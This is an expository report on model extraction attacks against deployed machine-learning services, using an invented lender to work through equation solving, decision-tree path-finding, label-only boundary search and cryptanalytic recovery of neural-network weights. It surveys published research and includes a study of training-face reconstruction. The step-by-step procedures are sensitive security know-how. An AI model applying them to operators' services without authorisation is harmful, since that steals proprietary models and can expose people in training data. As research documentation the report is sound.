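# Model extraction attacks on deployed machine-learning services and their use by the people the models judge

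## What a model extraction attack is and how a copy is judged

A model extraction attack is an attempt to rebuild a machine-learning model using only its answers, without access to its contents. The people attempting it send the model inputs, or watch it handle other people's inputs, and record its answers. With enough of these pairs, they can build a second model that gives much the same answers. The literature often calls this "model stealing", a term that fits a competitor who wants a product without paying for it better than it fits a rejected loan applicant.

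In this report, a machine-learning model is a function that takes a list of features describing a case and returns a prediction. Its developers set its internal numbers, the parameters, by fitting them to past cases. A deployed model is one that an organisation, the operator, uses on new cases. Operators commonly keep the parameters private and offer only an interface that accepts an input and returns an answer. A query is one input sent to the model to see its answer. Cloud companies sell this kind of access. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual arrangement, in which customers pay per query and see the model's inputs and outputs but not its design or parameters. The model that someone wants to rebuild is the target model, and the reconstruction is the copy (papers also call it a surrogate, substitute or clone).

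Take an invented lender whose target model uses two features, income and debts, both in thousands. It computes a score

z = income − 0.5 × debts − 2

and approves the loan when z is at least 0. It can also convert the score into a probability, 1/(1 + exp(−z)), which is its confidence in approval. An applicant with an income of 4 and debts of 2 has z = 1 and a probability of about 0.73, so the lender approves. An applicant with an income of 3 and debts of 4 has z = −1 and a probability of about 0.27, and the lender refuses. The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the decision changes. Here it is a straight line: income = 2 + 0.5 × debts.

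How much an outsider learns from one query depends on what the operator returns. Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, order the possible responses by how much they reveal. The least informative response is the label alone, "approve" or "deny". The next adds the confidence score for that label, and the one after that gives scores for several or all labels. The most informative response gives the raw values from which the model computes its probabilities, which for the lender means z. Some operators also supply explanations, such as a counterfactual explanation, which names a changed input that would have received the other decision. The refused applicant above might be told that an income of 4 would have been enough. Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026), in *SoK*, criticize researchers for using the term "black box" for nearly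 all of these situations, although labels and explanations give an attacker very different information.

To build a copy, the outsider assembles inputs and records the target's answer to each. The resulting table is much like the one the operator trained on, except that its last column holds the lender's decisions instead of repayment records. Any standard learning method can then fit a model to the table, though for a formula as small as the lender's, algebra may be enough without any training. The outsider can't learn much from too few answers, because different rules can fit them. The answers for the two applicants above fit the lender's real rule, but they also fit "approve if debts are below 3" and "approve if income is at least 3.5". Further queries help to the extent that they rule out such alternatives.

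### Where the idea came from

The problem grew out of the contest between spammers and spam filters. Earlier theorists had assumed that a spammer knew the filter perfectly. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek (2005) instead gave the spammer a test email account behind the filter, so the spammer could see which messages were blocked. The spammer starts with one message that the filter blocks, one that it lets through, and an ideal sales pitch, and tries to get a message through while changing the pitch as little as possible. Lowd and Meek wrote that the goal was "not to learn the entire decision surface".

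Lowd and Meek tried the method on filters they had trained on 500,000 hand-labelled Hotmail messages. In 16% of runs on one type of filter and 28% on the other, the method never found a single word that changed the filter's verdict. In the remaining runs, it usually came within 17% of the lowest possible cost, but the median number of queries ranged from about 9,000 to 261,000, depending on the filter and the list of words the spammer could use. They closed with questions more relevant to a loan applicant than to a spammer, asking whether an outsider could reverse-engineer a car insurer's rates and what anyone could learn by observation alone where test queries are too expensive.

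Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, named the attack and extended it to paid prediction services. They counted a copy as successful if it agreed with the target on close to 100% of the inputs that matter to the attacker. The services of Google, Amazon, Microsoft and BigML all returned precise confidence scores with their labels, and queries were cheap, with Google's prices starting at $0.50 per thousand. Tramèr and colleagues noted that, besides avoiding these charges, an attacker might use a copy to learn about the training data or to evade a fraud or malware detector. They attacked models they had trained in their own Amazon and BigML accounts, and their copies matched the targets on every input they tested.

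### What the copy is for

An attacker's purpose determines what counts as a good copy. Jagielski and colleagues distinguish two motives, theft and reconnaissance. A thief wants the model for less than the operator paid for data, engineering and computing time. An attacker doing reconnaissance wants to learn how a particular model behaves in order to do something else afterwards. In the security literature, that is usually another attack, such as crafting inputs that fool the model or working out whose records were in its training data.

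Extraction by affected people, meaning those the target model makes decisions about, is a form of reconnaissance. A loan applicant wants to know what this lender will decide about her and which change to her finances would alter the decision, and she has no use for the lending model as a product. Her technical problem is close to the spammer's, although the spammer is disguising a message and she may only want to learn what the lender will decide.

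She may also need far less than a thief does. If her debts are stuck at 4, she only needs to know that the lender's line then lies at an income of 4. Some experimental evidence suggests that partial copies take fewer queries. *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues, 2025), a review of how researchers evaluate these attacks, cites work by Okada and colleagues on image classifiers, in which a copy restricted to some of the target's categories scored higher than a full copy built with the same number of queries. This evidence is thin and concerns images, but the logic also applies to a person who cares about one part of a decision rule.

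The two purposes differ most clearly in how a copy should treat the target's mistakes. Suppose the lender refuses some people who would have repaid. A rival lender would prefer a copy that approves them, since they are good customers. The applicant needs a copy that refuses them too, because she wants to know what the lender will decide when she applies.

### Accuracy, fidelity and functional equivalence

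Two measures capture this difference. Accuracy is how often a model's answer matches the truth, which for the lender means whether the applicant in fact repays. Fidelity is how often the copy's answer matches the target's answer, right or wrong. Over N test cases:

accuracy of the copy = (cases where the copy's answer is true) / N

fidelity of the copy = (cases where the copy's answer equals the target's answer) / N

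*In Model Extraction, Don't Just Ask 'How?': Ask 'Why?'* (Jagielski and Papernot, 2020) judges a copy by its accuracy when the attacker's goal is theft, and by its fidelity, or agreement with the target, when the goal is reconnaissance. Its example uses three lines drawn through a set of red crosses and blue dots. The target's line misclassifies two crosses and two dots. A second line, at a slightly different angle, makes the same four mistakes, so it has perfect fidelity on those points and is the better copy for reconnaissance. A third line classifies every point correctly, so a thief would prefer it.

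Functional equivalence is stricter than high fidelity. It requires the copy and the target to give the same answer on every possible input, including inputs that nobody would ever submit. Their parameters can still differ. A lender that approved when 2 × income − debts − 4 was at least 0 would make the same decisions as the invented one, and nobody could tell the two formulas apart from their labels, however many they collected. Neural networks with different parameters can also be equivalent in many ways, so Jagielski and colleagues consider it impossible for an attacker who sees only answers to copy the parameters exactly. They also prove that checking whether two neural networks are equivalent is NP-hard even when both sets of parameters are known, which means that no efficient general method is known. In practice, people therefore estimate fidelity from a sample of inputs.

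Two accurate models of the same thing can still disagree. Suppose the target and the copy are each right about 90 of 100 applicants. If they err on the same ten people and the decision is yes-or-no, they give the same answer for everyone, and fidelity is 100%. If they err on different people, they disagree about twenty applicants, and fidelity is 80%. Even a copy that judged every applicant correctly would match the target only 90% of the time, because it would disagree about the ten people the lender misjudges.

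The 80% is a minimum, and actual agreement can be much higher. Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, derive the lowest possible average agreement for any set of yes-or-no models, and their formula also gives 80% for two models with 90% accuracy. They then compared 78 models of similar quality for predicting which people leaving Catalan prisons would return. Two models picked at random gave the same prediction for 91% of people, well above the worst case, because the models tended to make the same mistakes. Singh and Castillo suspect that agreement was also higher because they had put every model under the same constraints, such as never letting signs of rehabilitation raise a person's predicted risk. A lender's model and a stranger's copy of it may not agree as often.

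### Which inputs the test uses

A fidelity figure also depends on the inputs used to measure it. Tramèr and colleagues distinguished two error rates. Test error is the share of realistic inputs, distributed like the target's training data, on which the copy and the target disagree. Uniform error is the same share for inputs drawn uniformly from the whole input space, including implausible ones. For the models they studied, 10,000 random inputs gave a stable estimate of uniform error.

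The same copy can have different fidelity on real applicants and on evenly drawn inputs. Suppose a copy matches the lender's rule except that its constant is 1.7 instead of 2. It approves everyone whose true score is between −0.3 and 0, whom the lender refuses, and agrees with the lender on everyone else. If real applicants' scores are spread evenly from −5 to 5, the copy gets 3% of them wrong, so its fidelity is 97%. If the tester instead draws incomes and debts evenly between 0 and 20, the error falls to 1.5% and fidelity rises to 98.5%.

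Neural networks tend to show the opposite gap, with agreement higher on ordinary test data than on random inputs, and the difference can be large. Jagielski and colleagues repeatedly trained models on one set of clothing images to see how well an attacker could do with the target's exact training set. With all the random elements of training left to vary, the models agreed on 93.4% of ordinary test images, 67.1% of images altered to provoke mistakes, and 60.2% of random inputs. Training on ordinary images had left the models' behaviour on other inputs largely to chance. However, *From Counterfactuals to Trees* (2025), which tests attacks on random forests (models that average many decision trees), reports that fidelity on uniform inputs was often close to fidelity on test data.

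It makes sense for a thief to judge a copy on realistic inputs, since the copy will have to handle those. An applicant should care about agreement on a narrower set, variations of her own application. *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (2026) defines a measure that allows for this. It fixes one input of interest, specifies a distribution of inputs over which agreement matters, and averages the squared difference between the two models' probabilities over that distribution. The measure suits someone who cares about probabilities, but it can be small even when the copy predicts the wrong decision. An applicant with an income of 3.9 and debts of 4 has a true score of −0.1 and a probability of 0.475, so the lender refuses. The faulty copy gives her a score of 0.2 and a probability of 0.55, so it predicts approval, although the squared difference is under 0.006.

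### Errors near the decision boundary

That applicant shows the problem with relying on an average. Most of the lender's applicants are far from the line, and almost any sensible copy will match the lender's decisions on them. But the copy with 97% fidelity agrees with the lender only 70% of the time among applicants whose true score is within half a point of zero, and 40% of the time among those refused by less than half a point. Those narrowly refused applicants have the most reason to consult a copy, since paying off one debt might get them the loan. Someone who changes her finances just enough to satisfy this copy will end up in the narrow range where it is wrong.

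The arithmetic is invented, but researchers have measured the same pattern. In *AtomEx*, Tredowicz, Struski and colleagues (2026) built simple scorecards to reproduce an image classifier's decision on one category at a time, such as "beagle" or "school bus". The scorecards agreed with the classifier about 99% of the time, with accepted and rejected images weighted equally, but most of the rejected images were easy. When the rejected images came from the five categories that the classifier found most similar, agreement fell to 67% for beagles and 85% for school buses. The test sets held only about 60 accepted images per category. Tredowicz and colleagues could also use the classifier's internal representations, which an outsider lacks, so an outsider has no obvious reason to expect better agreement. Singh and Castillo likewise found that their prison models disagreed mainly about people close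 to the threshold.

Baltz, Hara and Aïvodji (2026), in *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity*, examine how much a copy's high fidelity tells us about how it treats individuals. They copied neural networks that make predictions from US census data, including whether a person earns more than $50,000, then produced thousands of slight variants of each copy by randomly switching off a small share of its units. On the income task, even where the variants kept high fidelity, the most divergent of them gave a different answer from the copy for 8% to 10% of people. Between 20% and 74% of people received a conflicting answer from at least one variant. The second range overstates the danger, because a single conflicting answer among 5,000 variants is enough to count a person as affected, so the 8% to 10% figure is more useful. An attacker who happened to obtain the most divergent variant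 would have seen little sign of this in its overall fidelity. Baltz and colleagues add that copies with similar fidelity can distribute their errors differently between racial groups, which matters to anyone who hopes to use a copy as evidence of discrimination.

### How researchers report their results

Many papers on extraction do not state which measure they use, on which inputs and after how many queries. Oliynyk and colleagues reviewed 47 papers on copying image classifiers, the largest branch of the field, and found no measure that all 47 reported. Few of the papers explicitly described a threat model, which states what the attacker knows, can do and wants, and some of those that did reported no test of the attack under the conditions described.

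Oliynyk and colleagues sorted the papers they reviewed by what data the attacker holds, what the target returns, and whether the attacker knows the target's architecture. This gave 24 possible combinations, of which a quarter had no papers and none had more than eleven. They regard comparisons as fair only between attacks in the same combination, so most claims that one attack beats another have little evidence behind them.

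Transferability, the measure most relevant to the decision boundary, is also the least consistently measured. It is the share of inputs crafted to fool the copy that also fool the target. Because these inputs involve small changes that flip a decision, transferability tests how closely the two models' boundaries match. But larger changes make a high score easier to get, and the twelve papers the reviewers compared allowed maximum changes from 0.01 to 0.9, so their scores are not comparable.

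The remedies that Oliynyk and colleagues recommend are mostly matters of discipline:

- Before the experiment, researchers should state what data the attacker has, what the target returns, what the attacker knows of its architecture, whether any model involved started from pre-trained parameters, and how many queries the attacker may make. Queries spent on checking the copy count towards that total.
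- During it, they should compare the attack with earlier ones that share its assumptions, and report fidelity as well as accuracy. The copy's accuracy means little unless the target's accuracy stands next to it. They should also remove the attack's components one at a time to see which of them matter.
- Afterwards, they should try the attack on real services and against current defences, publish failures and code, and warn operators whose models turn out to be vulnerable.

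Oksuz and colleagues argue that an attacker who exploits explanations should be compared with the same attacker without them, either by the fidelity each reaches with a fixed number of queries or by how many fewer queries the first needs to reach a fixed fidelity. Many studies also change the attack method, which makes it unclear how much the explanations contributed.

The experiments may use more queries than a deployed service would allow. Most of the image experiments used fewer than 50,000, often between 10,000 and 50,000, and attacks that start without any real data often needed millions. Oliynyk and colleagues compare these figures with a survey of AI practitioners, and they point out that a monitoring system may cut off a suspicious user after about a hundred queries. The most common survey answer was that outsiders could not query the deployed model at all. Unlimited access came second,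 but some respondents reported limits below 1,000 or even below 100 queries.

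## Solving for the parameters of simple models

For some models, a limit of 100 queries still allows more than an outsider needs. The invented lender's formula contains three unknown numbers: a weight for income, a weight for debts and a constant. An outsider who sees the lender's confidence scores can work out all three from three queries. Other simple models take more effort, but the outsider can still recover the target's rule or a close approximation. The procedure depends on the type of model and on what the operator returns.

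### Equation solving with confidence scores

This procedure requires confidence scores and the freedom to choose inputs. It suits logistic regression, the type of model the lender uses. A logistic regression multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results to a constant, and converts the total into a probability. With d features, x1 to xd, it computes

z = b + w1 × x1 + … + wd × xd

p = 1/(1 + exp(−z))

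The outsider chose the features and can see p. Solving the second equation for z gives

z = ln(p/(1 − p))

so each confidence score reveals z for that input. Every query therefore supplies one linear equation in d + 1 unknowns, namely the d weights and the constant b. As in school algebra, d + 1 such equations fix all the unknowns, provided that none merely repeats information in the others. With fewer equations, many different formulas would fit.

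The lender uses two features, so three queries are enough. The easiest inputs to work with are these:

| Income | Debts | Confidence in approval | ln(p/(1 − p)) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.119 | −2.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.269 | −1.00 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.076 | −2.50 |

The first row gives the constant, −2. One unit of income raises z by 1 and one unit of debts lowers it by 0.5, so the weights are 1 and −0.5. The outsider now has the whole formula and can compute the lender's decision for anyone without another query. Three decimal places are enough here, although an operator can make the result less precise by rounding more coarsely.

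The inputs need not contain zeros. The outsider could not work out the weight on debts from the scores of three applicants with no debts, but random inputs almost always avoid this problem. No input depends on an earlier answer, so the outsider can send them all in one batch.

Tramèr and colleagues tried the procedure on two-outcome logistic regressions they had trained on public datasets. They needed 41 queries on average and 113 at most. The copies made the same decisions as the originals in every test, and their probabilities differed from the originals' by less than a billionth on average. The size of the training set does not affect the number of queries. Even if a lender fits its formula to a million past loans, an attacker still has only three parameters to find.

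Models with more than two outcomes have more parameters, and their equations have no closed-form solution, but an ordinary training routine can solve them numerically. One such model, which predicted a person's race from census data, had 530 parameters. Tramèr and colleagues used 265 queries to make a copy that agreed with it on 99.96% of test inputs, and 530 queries to make one that agreed on all of them. A small neural network for the same task had 2,225 parameters and took 11,125 queries to copy with 99.96% agreement. The training routine is less dependable for neural networks because it can settle on parameters that fit the answers fairly well but differ from the target's.

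Some models expose their training data along with their parameters. Tramèr and colleagues studied a variant of logistic regression that stores some of its training cases inside the model, and they recovered recognizable images of handwritten digits by solving for those cases. They also copied a face-recognition model with 41,216 queries, then used the copy to reconstruct the faces of all 40 people in its training set. They estimated that reconstructing the faces by querying the original model directly would take about 800,000 queries. None of the cloud services they reviewed offered the logistic regression variant, but the results show that copying a model can harm people other than its operator.

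### Path-finding in decision trees

A decision tree asks a series of questions about single features, such as "is income below 3?", and each answer leads to another question or to a final prediction, called a leaf. Suppose the lender replaces its formula with a tree that has three leaves:

- If income is below 3, it refuses with confidence 0.88.
- If income is at least 3 and debts are at most 4, it approves with confidence 0.93.
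- If income is at least 3 and debts are above 4, it refuses with confidence 0.71.

Equation solving doesn't work here, because the score stays constant within each leaf and then jumps. But the score also identifies the leaf, since different leaves usually have different scores. The path-finding procedure that Tramèr and colleagues devised uses label and score together as an identifier. It requires confidence scores, freely chosen inputs, and knowledge of each feature's range, here 0 to 10:

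1. Query any input. An applicant with an income of 5 and debts of 2 gets "approve, 0.93".
2. Hold debts at 2 and try the extremes of income. An income of 10 gives the same answer, but an income of 0 gives "refuse, 0.88", so the leaf ends somewhere between 0 and 5. Repeatedly testing the midpoint of the remaining interval locates the edge at 3.
3. Do the same for the other features. With income at 5, debts of 10 give "refuse, 0.71", and the edge turns out to be at 4. The outsider now knows that this leaf covers incomes of at least 3 with debts of at most 4.
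4. Both refusals had new scores, so each belongs to an unexplored leaf. Repeat the search from an input in each of them, and stop when no new leaf appears.

For a feature with a fixed list of values, such as type of employment, the outsider simply tries each value.

Queries with missing features can make this much faster. When a BigML tree reached a question about a feature missing from the query, it stopped and returned the prediction attached to that question. An outsider could therefore uncover the tree from the top down. An empty query to the lender's tree would stop at the first question. Adding only the debts would change nothing, while adding only the income would move the query past it, so the first question must concern income. BigML's response also listed the feature on which the query had stopped.

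Tramèr and colleagues compared the two versions on eight trees that BigML users had published. On a tree of tax data with 318 leaves, incomplete queries cut the total number of queries from 101,057 to 29,609. Another tree, which predicted how people like their steak, had 193 leaves but only 28 distinct identifiers. The search with complete queries missed many of its leaves and reached 92% fidelity on test inputs, while the copy made with incomplete queries matched the tree on every tested input.

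When two leaves share an identifier, an outsider can miss the boundary between them. If both of the lender's refusing leaves had a confidence of 0.88, an outsider who started with an income of 5 and debts of 6 could lower the income to 0 without seeing any change, and would miss the question about income on that path.

The problem becomes severe without scores. In *TrEEStealer*, Sander, Rabich and colleagues (2026) reran the path-finding code on ten trees trained with BigML's default settings, giving it only the predictions. For the eight trees that predicted categories, fidelity ranged from 0.54 to 0.95. The other two trees predicted numbers, which can identify leaves without scores. The code copied one perfectly with 28,088 queries, but reached a fidelity of only 0.03 on the other because it hit the experiment's one-hour limit.

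Path-finding recovers the target's actual questions and thresholds. *From Counterfactuals to Trees*, which studies extraction from counterfactual explanations, pursues the easier goal of functional equivalence, so the questions in the copy can be in a different order from those in the target.

### The attacks on Amazon and BigML

Tramèr and colleagues also ran these procedures over the internet against their own models on Amazon and BigML. The copies agreed with the originals on every tested input. On BigML, they offered a credit-risk tree for paid use and copied it from a second account. Amazon did not let owners download their models, so the researchers could attack their own models there without knowing the parameters.

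| Service | Target model | Queries | Time in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Logistic regression, handwritten digits | 650 | 70 |
| Amazon | Logistic regression, income from census data | 1,485 | 149 |
| BigML | Decision tree, German credit data | 1,150 | 631 |
| BigML | Decision tree, steak survey | 4,013 | 2,088 |

At the time, Amazon charged $0.0001 per prediction, so the larger of its two models cost about 15 cents to copy. BigML's minimum charge ranged from $0.10 to $5 per thousand predictions, depending on the user's subscription, and a model's owner could set a higher fee.

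These results are dated, and the researchers obtained them under favourable conditions. BigML's public gallery listed the features the credit tree used, along with their types and ranges. Both services also accepted any well-formed input, whether or not it described a real person. An outsider can learn far less from a lender that decides only on genuine applications.

### Boundary search when only labels come back

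Labels alone, without scores, can locate the decision boundary. Suppose an applicant with an income of 5 wants to know how much debt the lender will accept, and knows that the limit is between 0 and 10. She asks about a debt of 5, and the lender approves, so the limit is between 5 and 10. It refuses her at 7.5, so the limit is between 5 and 7.5. Each answer halves the interval, so after n answers its width is 10/2ⁿ. After ten answers, the interval around the true limit of 6 is 10/1,024 wide, just under 0.01.

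Choosing the inputs greatly reduces the number of cases needed. *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction* (Chandrasekaran, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2018) compares searching with chosen inputs to learning from randomly drawn cases. To find a threshold with error ε, the number of random cases has to grow roughly as 1/ε, while the number of chosen cases grows only as log(1/ε). For an error of one thousandth of the range, that means about a thousand random cases or about ten chosen ones.

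Lowd and Meek turned this search into a procedure for recovering every weight of a linear model, whose boundary is a straight line or its equivalent in more dimensions. The procedure needs one approved case, one refused case, and features that the outsider can vary continuously. The cases can be the two applicants from the start of the report, one approved with an income of 4 and debts of 2, and the other refused with an income of 3 and debts of 4.

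1. Turn the approved applicant into the refused one, one feature at a time. Raising debts from 2 to 4 still leads to approval. Lowering income from 4 to 3 then leads to refusal, so income matters and a higher income helps.
2. Keep debts at 4 and search between those two incomes for the boundary. It is at 4.
3. Call the weight on income 1, since labels can't reveal the overall scale of the parameters anyway. Then raise income to 5, which puts the applicant exactly one unit above the boundary.
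4. Raise debts until the lender refuses, which happens just above 6. Two extra units of debt have cancelled one unit of income, so the weight on debts is −0.5.
5. Repeat the fourth step for any other features. The constant follows from a point on the boundary: 4 − 0.5 × 4 + b = 0, so b is −2.

The copy gives the right decisions, but because that scale remains unknown, it can't reproduce the lender's confidence scores.

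Yes-or-no features, such as whether an applicant owns a home, don't allow this search because they have no values in between. Lowd and Meek proved that, for a linear model with only such features, even deciding whether a given feature can ever affect the decision is NP-complete, which means no efficient general method is known. But they found an efficient way to get a favourable decision with at most twice as many changes as necessary. *Near-Optimal Evasion of Convex-Inducing Classifiers* extends this result beyond linear models to those for which either the approved or the refused cases form a region without dents or holes. Its algorithms find close to the smallest change needed without reconstructing the boundary.

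Tramèr and colleagues measured how many more queries an attack needs when the service withholds confidence scores. For two-outcome logistic regressions, the Lowd–Meek procedure needed about 2,050 queries on average, 50 times as many as equation solving. They also tried adaptive retraining, which trains a rough copy on random inputs, queries the inputs that copy is least certain about, retrains it, and repeats. This took 827 queries on average to reach 99% fidelity. For models with more outcomes, it needed 26,000 queries on average and 65,000 at most to pass 99.9% fidelity, about a hundred times as many as equation solving. Even 65,000 queries would have cost $6.50 at Amazon's price, so withholding scores protected these models mainly by making an attack slower and more conspicuous.

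Later methods narrowed the gap for linear models. Chandrasekaran and colleagues tested an algorithm that tracks all the boundaries consistent with the answers so far, then picks a query that will rule out many of them. It recovered a linear model with 64 features from 900 labels, with an error of at most 0.0001 in the direction of the boundary. The Lowd–Meek procedure used 1,879 queries on the same data and ended with an error of 0.665. Chandrasekaran and colleagues warn, however, that this geometric error often doesn't correspond directly to how many cases a model gets wrong.

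Their results for decision trees are weaker evidence. With labels alone, they needed 244,188 queries to copy a tree trained on census data, while path-finding needed 18,323. The copy was right about 80.2% of test cases and the target about 81.2%, but similar accuracy doesn't show that the copy's predictions closely match the target's. On the steak survey, the copy's accuracy was 73.1% and the target's was 52.1%. If both figures come from the same test cases, the two trees must disagree on at least 21% of them.

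Labels can also settle cases that nobody has queried. *Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries* (Otto, Kurtz and colleagues, 2026) shows how to find all such cases for a linear model. The model must approve any applicant whose features are an average of those of approved applicants. It must also refuse some applicants nobody has asked about. Going from the approved applicant (income 4, debts 2) to the refused one (income 3, debts 4) and the same distance again leads to an income of 2 and debts of 6. The lender must refuse that applicant too, because a straight path crosses a straight boundary only once. Checking whether the known labels settle a case is a linear optimization problem, which standard software solves quickly. An outsider can use this check to avoid querying cases that are already settled, and it also works on answers to queries the outsider didn't choose.

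### How these procedures fail

An outsider who assumes the wrong type of model may not notice the mistake. Suppose the lender uses the three-leaf tree, but the outsider assumes it is a logistic regression and sends the three inputs from the first table. All three have incomes below 3, so the lender refuses them with confidence 0.88, which makes the probability of approval 0.12. The equations then give a constant of −1.99 and weights of zero, so the copy refuses everyone. It fits the three answers perfectly because a formula with three free parameters can nearly always fit three answers. Only a further query can expose the mistake. For example, the lender approves an applicant with an income of 5 and debts of 2, whom the copy refuses.

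As a remedy, Tramèr and colleagues propose trying several types of model on the same recorded answers and testing each copy on answers set aside. Guessing too broad a type makes copying less efficient. When they copied the 530-parameter model as a neural network with 111,005 parameters, ten times as many queries gave only 99.5% agreement. Chandrasekaran and colleagues add that queries chosen to identify the parameters of one type of model may work poorly for fitting another.

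Hidden preprocessing is another source of error. If the lender sorted incomes into bands and treated everyone between 0 and 2 alike, incomes of 0 and 1 would get the same score, and the outsider would conclude that income didn't matter. Amazon did this by default, dividing each numeric feature into bands and giving each band its own weight. Tramèr and colleagues found the edges of the bands by searching for jumps in the confidence score, then solved for the weights. Amazon also accepted queries with missing features, which helped because a query with a single feature filled in left only one unknown. Rescaling causes no error, because if the lender divides income by ten before applying its weight, the copy's weight is just a tenth as large.

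Unknown features are harder to deal with, and Lowd and Meek left open the question of when an outsider could infer them. Suppose the lender also counts years at the current address, so that its real score is

z = income − 0.5 × debts + 0.2 × years − 3

An outsider who doesn't know this, and whose test applications all list five years at the current address, will recover the original formula with its constant of −2. The copy is correct for anyone with five years at their address. For someone who has just moved, it overstates the score by 1, so it wrongly predicts approval for an income of 3.5 and debts of 2. The error matters less to an applicant who tests variations of her own application, because the copy is correct for her as long as her hidden features stay the same.

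The target may also change during the attack. Suppose the lender lowers its constant from −2 to −2.5 after answering the first two queries in the table. The third query now gives z = −3 instead of −2.5, and the outsider concludes that the weight on debts is −1, twice its real value. Repeating the first query at the end would reveal the change, since its score would have fallen from 0.119 to 0.076. One outdated answer can also send a boundary search into the wrong half of the interval, and later answers can't correct the error. Lowd and Meek asked whether knowledge of a frequently retrained spam filter would still be useful the next day, but did not test this.

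### Where simple models are still in use

The procedures help affected people only where operators still use models of this kind, as many in banking apparently do. Otto and colleagues write that linear models remain widely used because people can interpret them, and that banks often face restrictions on nonlinear predictors. Sander and colleagues list credit-risk prediction among the current uses of decision trees. Simple models may also last because, as Vidal and Ferry (2026) explain in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, several models often predict about equally well, so an operator can choose a simpler one and lose little accuracy.

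None of these three works counts how many such models are in service. The closest evidence for fraud detection is Sander and colleagues' mention of intrusion detection, a related task. None of the works gives an example of a simple model deciding claims for public benefits, so a claimant has less reason than a loan applicant to assume that a simple model is judging her.

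## Copying a neural network

A neural network may have thousands or millions of parameters, and no short list of equations connects them to its answers. An outsider can copy a network in two ways. The first is to recover its parameters, layer by layer, from precisely chosen queries. The copy can be almost exact, but so far this method works only on small networks of certain types, and it has taken from about 65,000 to more than 100 billion queries. The second is to train a substitute, a new network fitted to the target's answers. This doesn't require knowing the target's design and often takes fewer queries, but it does require suitable inputs, and the substitute may differ from the target in ways that are hard to notice.

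### How a ReLU network breaks into linear pieces

A neural network passes its inputs through layers of units. Each unit multiplies the values it receives by weights, adds up the results and a constant, applies a fixed function to the total, and passes the output to the next layer. In a ReLU (rectified linear unit) network, that function is max(0, total). A unit with a positive total is on and outputs that total unchanged, while a unit with a negative total is off and outputs zero.

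As long as no unit in a ReLU network switches on or off, the network only multiplies and adds, so its output follows a linear formula like the lender's. When a change in the input switches a unit, a different linear formula applies. The boundaries between the regions where each formula applies depend on the units' weights.

Suppose the lender wants to be stricter with people whose debts are high relative to their income, and adds one ReLU unit to its score:

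z = income − 0.5 × debts − 2 − max(0, debts − 0.5 × income − 2)

For an applicant with an income of 4 and debts of 2, the unit's total is −2, so the unit is off and the old formula applies. If her debts rise to 6, the total is 2, the unit is on, and z falls to −3 instead of the −1 that the old formula would give. Whenever the unit is on, z = 1.5 × income − 1.5 × debts. The decision boundary now bends where income and debts are both 4. For debts up to 4, the lender still requires an income of at least 2 + 0.5 × debts, but for larger debts it requires an income at least as high as the debts.

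### Recovering weights from the switching points

Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, compared this problem to breaking a cipher, where an attacker chooses messages and studies their encrypted versions to find the secret key. Their attack requires the network's numerical output, to high precision. On the lender's new score, it would go roughly like this:

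1. Hold income at 4, vary the debts, and convert each confidence score into z. At low debts, each extra thousand lowers z by 0.5. At high debts, it lowers z by 1.5. A unit must switch somewhere in between, and repeatedly halving the range locates the switch at 4.
2. Measure how z responds to each feature just before and just after the switch. For debts, the slope goes from −0.5 to −1.5, a change of −1. For income, it goes from 1 to 1.5, a change of 0.5.
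3. Take the ratio of the two changes. The rest of the formula responds in the same way on both sides, so the changes come from the unit that switched. Its weights on debts and income must therefore be in the ratio −1 to 0.5, and the true weights, 1 and −0.5, have the same ratio.
4. Find the constant. The unit's total is zero where it switches, so 1 × 4 − 0.5 × 4 + b = 0, which makes b equal to −2.

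Searching along other lines through the input space reveals other units.

The ratio leaves the scale of the weights unknown, but the scale doesn't affect the answers. If a unit's weights and constant are all doubled, and the weight that the next layer gives to its output is halved, every answer stays the same. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Canales-Martínez, Chavez-Saab and colleagues, 2023) lists other changes that nobody could detect from outside, such as reordering the units in a layer or merging two identical ones. The best possible copy is therefore one that is functionally equivalent to the target, which is enough for an applicant.

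Finding the sign of a unit's weights is a more serious problem. The slopes show where the unit switches on or off, but not on which side it is active, because reversing the signs of all its weights gives the same edge. In the lender's short formula, adjusting the other terms could make up for a wrong sign, but this generally doesn't work in a deeper network.

Once the outsider knows the first layer, she can compute its outputs and treat the second layer as the first layer of a smaller network. But she can't set the second layer's inputs freely, because she controls them only through the first layer. On average, half of the previous layer's units are also off at any given point, which hides the weights attached to them, so she has to combine measurements from several switching points to recover each unit's weights. Carlini and colleagues also found that an error of about one in a million in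 the first layer grew to one in ten thousand in the second, which could prevent recovery of the third. They added a step that makes the recovered weights more precise before the attack moves to the next layer.

### From shallow networks to deep ones

Carlini and colleagues copied a digit-recognition network with 100,480 parameters in under an hour, using about 3 million queries. Nearly all of its parameters were in one hidden layer of 128 units, between the inputs and the output. The deepest network they attacked had three hidden layers and about 1,100 parameters. The main obstacle was finding the sign of each unit's weights, because in general the attack had to try every combination of signs in a layer, and a layer of 256 units has 2^256 combinations.

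Canales-Martínez and colleagues removed the need for this search. Their method starts at a unit's switching point and nudges the input in two opposite directions, chosen so that this unit's total changes much more than the others'. The output tends to move more in the direction that turns the unit on, because a unit that is off blocks the change. A single comparison can give the wrong answer, so they repeated the test at 200 points per unit. On an image classifier with eight hidden layers of 256 units and about 1.2 million weights, they found all the signs in 32 minutes on a 256-core computer.

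That result was not a complete copy. Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues (2025) point out in *Navigating the Deep* that the experiment assumed the attacker already knew the weights apart from their signs, and that the existing method for finding those weights failed in practice beyond the third layer. They traced the failure to two causes. In deeper layers, the switching points often gave too few independent equations, which led to wrong weights. The attack could also mistake a switching point from a later layer for one in the layer it was working on.

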